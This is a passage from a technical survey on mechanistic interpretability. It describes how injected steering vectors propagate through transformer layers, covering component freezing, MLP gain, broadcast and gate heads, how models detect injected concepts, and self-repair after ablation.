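| Did the change reach this layer and position? | length of D, relative to the stream | two forward passes | the difference exceeds numerical noise | injecting a zero vector gives a similar length |
| Does the original direction survive? | projection of D onto v | one inner product per layer and position | the direction keeps its meaning | D is long but its cosine with v is low |
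| Where does a small push go on this prompt? | the prompt's Jacobian times v | a few passes | the response is close to linear | the prediction differs from D, or halving v doesn't halve D |
| Which of many directions would most affect this output? | one token's unembedding row, pulled back | one forward and one backward pass | as above | the top candidates have little effect when injected |
| Which words does the change promote, near the output? | logit lens on both runs, subtracted | one matrix multiplication per run | later blocks add little | word fragments, or the same tokens on unrelated prompts |
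| Which words does it promote, in the middle layers? | Jacobian lens | for each of 10 to 100 prompts, as many backward passes as the stream has dimensions | the effect is similar across contexts, and the concept has a one-token name | filler tokens, or a blank reading although the output changes |
| How close is this layer to the final prediction? | tuned lens | under an hour of training on eight GPUs | whatever predicts the output is of interest | the reading barely changes when an average stream replaces the real one |
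| Where do many similar injections end up? | fitted map times v | recorded activations and one regression | the injections resemble the variation in the fitting data | it predicts D no better than the average D of other injections |
| What happens to a property with no single word? | linear probe at each layer | labelled texts and seconds of fitting per layer | the probe follows the property and not a correlated cue | random vectors of equal length move the score as much |
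| Does the output depend on what the readout found? | removal of that part of D | one more run per direction | other directions don't carry the same information | removing a random part of the same length has the same effect |

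## Which parts of the network carry, strengthen or cancel the change

A readout can show that a change reached layer 20 without identifying the attention heads or MLPs that carried it there. To find them, the experimenter splits the difference vector D into the contributions of individual components, then reruns the altered prompt with one component's output fixed at its value from the unaltered run.

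### Splitting D and freezing components

From one layer to the next, D changes only by what the two blocks add:

D(m, t) = D(m−1, t) + ΔA(m, t) + ΔM(m, t)

Here ΔA is the attention block's output in the altered run minus its output in the unaltered run, and ΔM is the same difference for the MLP. The attention output is a sum over heads and the MLP output is a sum over neurons, so ΔA can be split by head and ΔM by neuron. The inner product of each term with a readout direction w is that component's contribution to the reading. These contributions and w·v add up exactly to w·D.

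Suppose w·v is 4, a head at layer 12 adds 3, and an MLP at layer 14 subtracts 2, so the reading is 5. These contributions don't include the effects a component has through later components. If the MLP subtracted 2 only because the head had added 3, the head's total effect on the reading is 3 − 2 = 1.

Freezing a head's output measures the total effect of its response to the injection. The experimenter repeats the altered run, but replaces the head's output with its value from the unaltered run and lets the later layers recompute. In the example, the reading drops from 5 to 4. The reverse test inserts the head's altered output into the unaltered run to show whether the head's response is enough on its own to change the reading. Freezing is more precise than setting the output to zero, which also removes whatever the head was doing before the injection.

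The reductions from freezing components one at a time may not add up to the whole effect. If two heads carry the same information and a later block needs only one of them, freezing either head alone does nothing, while freezing both removes the whole effect. If the block needs both heads, freezing either one removes the whole effect. Components are therefore worth freezing in groups as well as individually.

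### What heads copy and where they attend

A head's output can change because the streams it copies from have changed, or because its attention has moved. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, separate the two exactly:

change in output = (change in values × altered weights) + (unaltered values × change in weights)

The values are the vectors the head copies. For example, if the attention on one token rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the value there rises from 1 to 3, that token's contribution to the output rises from 0.2 to 1.5. We can split this increase into the change in value times the new attention, 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the change in attention times the old value, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. But 0.6 of the first term is there only because the value and the attention both changed. Using the old attention and the new value instead would give 0.4 and 0.9, so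 a report should state which version it uses.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, blocked steering's effect on one part of the network at a time in three models. Holding all attention weights at what they were without steering reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, while doing the same to the value vectors reduced it by 64%. Subtracting the steering vector from the MLPs' inputs reduced it by 45%. The reductions add up to more than 100% because these parts interact. Steering vectors therefore seem to act mainly by changing what attention heads copy, with a large contribution from the MLPs, and hardly at all by changing where the heads attend.

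This result may depend on where the vector is added. Cheng and colleagues added it at every position, so part of its effect was to shift all the attention scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. When Hahami and colleagues altered one sentence out of five, attention moved strongly towards it. A vector added at one position makes that position stand out, so freezing the attention weights should reduce the vector's effect more than when it is added everywhere. Cheng and colleagues also studied only one behaviour.

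### How strongly the MLPs respond

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how strongly each MLP responds to a direction v of length 1 from the layer before it:

MLP gain = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(r)‖ over random directions r of length 1

For J-lens vectors, the gain was near 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle of the network and fell again near the output. For the directions that single neurons write, the gain stayed near 1 throughout. SAE directions had higher gains when their J-lens readings peaked more sharply on a few tokens. In the early middle layers, the top 1% of SAE directions had higher gains than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that single-token vectors only approximate the directions the MLPs respond to.

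Gain is measured relative to a random vector, so a gain of 10 doesn't mean that a change grows tenfold at each layer. If an MLP turns a random vector of length 1 into an output of length 0.05, a gain of 10 means an output of length 0.5. Gain also ignores the output's direction, so an MLP that erased v by writing −v could still have a high gain.

The researchers acknowledge that giving the MLP v without its usual context is another weakness. For example, a neuron might add a contribution from v to one from the rest of the stream, then output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

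| Contribution from v | Contribution from the rest | Output from v alone | Change in output when v joins the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The gain is based on the third column, but the fourth column shows what an injection produces. v appears to have an effect in the second row and none in the third, when it actually has an effect only in the third.

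In the paired run, the length of ΔM divided by the length of D before the MLP gives the MLP's actual response at that layer. The sign of their inner product shows whether the MLP adds to or subtracts from the change along its current direction. The published gains still help in choosing which directions to inject.

### Heads that relay a change to other tokens

A change can reach a later token only through attention. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in copying J-lens vectors, using only the heads' weights. Each head has a matrix that turns the stream at one position into what the head would write at another. They scored the matrix on how much it amplifies J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and on how faithfully it copies them. Copying is faithful if the output for "spider" is closer to the "spider" vector than to the vectors for other tokens. The second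 score subtracts the same measure for random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well scores zero. They ranked the middle-layer heads on both scores and selected the top 1% by each head's worse rank.

These relay heads, which the paper calls broadcast heads, are mostly in the first half of the middle layers. The researchers zeroed the outputs of these heads at every token, and did the same to equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

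| Measure | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the top next-token prediction changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads intact) | 0.09 | slightly above the intact rate |

The heads clearly matter for reporting an injection and much less for ordinary text. The selection used weights alone, so it didn't favour heads that happened to affect the reports. But the injected vectors were J-lens vectors, the kind the heads were selected to copy, so other heads may carry other kinds of vector. Zeroing the heads also removed everything else they do. Holding the heads at their values from the uninjected run would show how much of the drop comes from losing the injected signal.

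In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) located the layer where such a transfer happens. They gave Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and copied the stream at one layer and position from the second run into the first. Copying it at the city's token changed the answer up to layer 24 but not after, while copying it at the last token changed the answer only from layer 25 on.

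A vector injected at the city's token after this handoff could leave a long D there without affecting the answer. The handoff layer varies with the task, and was 21 or 22 when the model only had to name a country's capital. Copying the stream one layer at a time is a sensible check before choosing a source layer, and takes one run per layer.

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) alone would have been misleading about which token mattered, because it showed "Texas" both at the city's token and, from layer 23, at the last token. Swapping the state at the city's token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, but swapping it at the last token did so in at most 8%. On the Dallas prompt, the last-token swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city's token and doesn't use the copy at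 the last one. However, later layers may also read the state at the last token along a direction that the J-lens swap doesn't change. In the same study, J-lens swaps almost always failed on antonyms and translations, although copying the whole stream vector worked.

Some added vectors can change the output without further processing by later heads and MLPs. To make the model name a different capital, the researchers added that capital's logit-lens direction at the last token. This worked for at least 90% of items from layer 7 on, while the J-lens direction reached that level only at layer 28. At the country's token, J-lens swaps worked better, succeeding in 73% of pairs at layer 20, compared with 2% for logit-lens swaps. The likely reason is that the logit-lens direction reaches the unembedding almost unchanged through the skip connections, while the J-lens direction depends on later heads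 and MLPs to turn it into an answer.

### A change that takes effect through other directions

An injected vector can also work through directions it did not contain where it was injected. The concept-vector swaps described earlier gave a small example. Swapping the remainder (the part that J-lens vectors don't explain) worked in 5% of trials, and in none once the researchers clamped the J-lens coordinates.

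Gurnee and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind in questions with an unspoken step. For each of 90 questions, they built a vector for the unspoken concept from other prompts that imply it. The 25 best J-lens vectors explained 10% to 15% of each vector. They then swapped the concept for another and counted how often the matching answer ranked first.

| What they swapped | Success |
|---|---|
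| the two concepts' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| the part of each concept vector that J-lens vectors explain | 61% |
| the remainder | 28% |
| the remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

About four fifths of the remainder's effect therefore depended on J-lens coordinates that the swap had not changed. Later layers apparently read the remainder and wrote the new concept along J-lens directions. A J-lens reading could detect this a few layers after the source layer, but not at the source layer itself.

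The clamp keeps the new concept out of the J-lens directions, but it also holds the original concept in them, where it still makes the original answer more likely. This competition could explain some of the fall from 28% to 6%. Injecting a concept into a prompt with no competing concept avoids the problem. In the experiment where the model was asked to report an injected thought, clamping also removed nearly all of the remainder's effect, although that effect was already small.

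### How a model comes to report an injection

A model's report that a concept has been injected is a good test case because the vector for "bread" has no obvious connection to the answer "yes, I detect something". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a steered model will naturally talk about the injected concept, but needs an extra step of processing to notice the injection. The paper leaves open the mechanism by which the model notices it.

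*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced that step in the 62-layer Gemma3-27B. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and replaced each later block's output with its average from uninjected runs. The MLP at layer 45 mattered most. Replacing its output lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose output from an injected run clearly raised detection when inserted into an uninjected run.

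To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, which are trained substitutes that write an MLP's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This revealed a chain with two links:

1. In the layers just after the injection, many features become more active as the injection gets stronger. Different concepts activate different ones. The researchers call these features evidence carriers.
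2. The carriers suppress gate features in later layers, which otherwise promote the answer "No".

Removing the carriers' response roughly doubled the activation of the main gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Holding the top gates at their uninjected values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The features that most directly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. The injection therefore produces a "Yes" mainly by switching off a default "No". A readout that lists only what a change adds would miss this. The sparse decomposition has this problem unless the experimenter also decomposes −D.

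The evidence linking the gates to the answer is stronger than the evidence linking the carriers to the gates. The researchers selected the carriers partly because their weights suppress the gate, so removing them was likely to raise it, although removing features with weak connections to the gate had little effect. There are also hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the top ones reduced detection only modestly. The model names the concept through a largely separate route. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim of detection, freezing the gates lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

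Removing any single attention layer had little effect on detection, which seems to conflict with the relay-head result. One possible reason is that relay heads in other layers compensate when one layer is removed, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed all the relay heads at once. They also injected the vector only into the user's message, so attention had to carry the signal to the reply. Attention matters less if the vector is already present where the model answers.

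Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten token positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They designed this task so that attention has to carry the information. In models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, they found 32 middle-layer "gate heads" that affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that help select which one.

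To separate the two roles, they started from a run with no injection, then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from one injection and the router heads' outputs with those from a second injection at a different position. The models named the position of the router heads' injection in about 38% to 40% of trials and that of the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%. Holding the gate heads at their uninjected outputs suppressed position reports even when the router heads still carried the injection's position.

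Injection increased the router heads' attention to the token just after the injected one, not to the injected token itself. Earlier heads had apparently already moved the signal to that next token. Measuring D only at the injected token and the final token would miss this intermediate step.

The size of a change explained little about which concepts the models located well. For well-located concepts, the changes in the gate heads' keys (the vectors that determine how much attention a token receives) were only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for concepts the models often missed. But the heads' queries, which are compared with those keys, lined up better with the changes and responded 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. The length of D can therefore be nearly the same for two injections that affect a head differently.

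### Self-repair and standing opposition

The best-studied form of cancellation appears when researchers remove something. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. They compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself contributes to that score:

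self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

Some of it required no response from any head or MLP. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal,

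change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The score falls by 0.19 less than the direct effect, which looks like self-repair even though no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they consider this figure rough because such fractions are hard to measure.

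Another part of the self-repair came from MLP neurons that were already cancelling some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a score and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons accounted for much of it on any one token, but these neurons differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably had no single explanation.

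Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that it is opposition of this standing kind. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied their signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1). They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict:

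contribution = own + γλ

As λ fell, the contribution of a backup that switches on after damage would stay flat and then rise suddenly, while that of a component that always responds in proportion would follow a straight line with slope γ. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the direction opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked, perhaps because changing one or two neurons hardly alters the length of the residual stream vector.

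If this account is right, self-repair and the damping of an injected vector may have the same cause. For example, if a signal adds 1 to a score and a later component responds to it with a slope of −0.4, removing the signal lowers the score by 0.6 instead of 1, which looks like repair. Doubling the signal raises the score by 0.6 instead of 1, which looks like damping. But Ahmad and colleagues weakened or reversed a signal without ever raising it above its normal level, and the response levelled off beyond full reversal. Injecting v and −v at several sizes would show whether the response stays linear in both directions.

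Standing opposition does not easily explain every compensating component. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads that retrieve an answer from the text in Pythia-410M. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token the model already predicts, almost stopped doing so, and backup heads contributed more. The researchers then restored the retrieval heads and hid their output only from selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads again suppressed less, as expected from standing opposition, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The backup heads must therefore respond to the loss by some less direct route.

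### Telling cancellation from normalisation and insensitivity

An injection may have little effect because later layers counteract it, because normalisation reduces its influence, or because later layers barely respond to its direction. Comparing the paired runs and freezing a few parts of the network can distinguish these cases.

| Explanation | What the components do | What restores the effect |
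|---|---|---|
| Active compensation | some later blocks change their outputs so as to oppose the change | freezing those blocks |
| Normalisation | they need not respond at all | holding the divisors at their unaltered values |
| Insensitivity | their outputs hardly change | no freeze does; a larger injection or another direction may |

The length of D gives a first indication of whether the network cancels the change. Because the skip connections keep v in the stream, D at the source position can become shorter than v only if some block's output changes in the opposite direction. Blocks that don't respond to v leave it intact. If D keeps its length, it can still shrink relative to the stream or to other changes without any component opposing it. In the first case the stream may have grown, and in the second the low-rank bottleneck may have favoured the other changes.

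A transformer's output changes little within the plateaus around ordinary residual-stream states, and its sensitivity also varies widely with the direction of the change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that changes in the most responsive directions produced up to about 70 times as much KL divergence at the output as changes in the least responsive ones. A weak effect from one vector is therefore poor evidence that the network is actively correcting the change.

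To find which component is responsible, the experimenter can adapt a measure from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). That paper removes a set of heads twice, once with another component u free to respond and once with u frozen, and counts the difference in performance as u's repair. For an injection, the corresponding quantity is

cancelled by u = effect with u frozen − effect with u free

If an injection raises a token's score by 2 normally and by 3.1 with u frozen, u cancelled 1.1 of the increase. Rulli et al. and Bigelow et al. both saw probe readings return towards normal after an injection, and this test would show whether particular blocks caused that return.

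Repeating the freezes with random vectors of the same length shows whether the opposition is specific to v. If later blocks oppose v but not the random vectors, they are responding to what v represents, whereas equal opposition to both means the network damps disturbances in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used a similar control in a vision model, comparing the removal of each block with disturbances of the same size at the same place that were unrelated to what the block had computed. The model's compensation for the removal depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.
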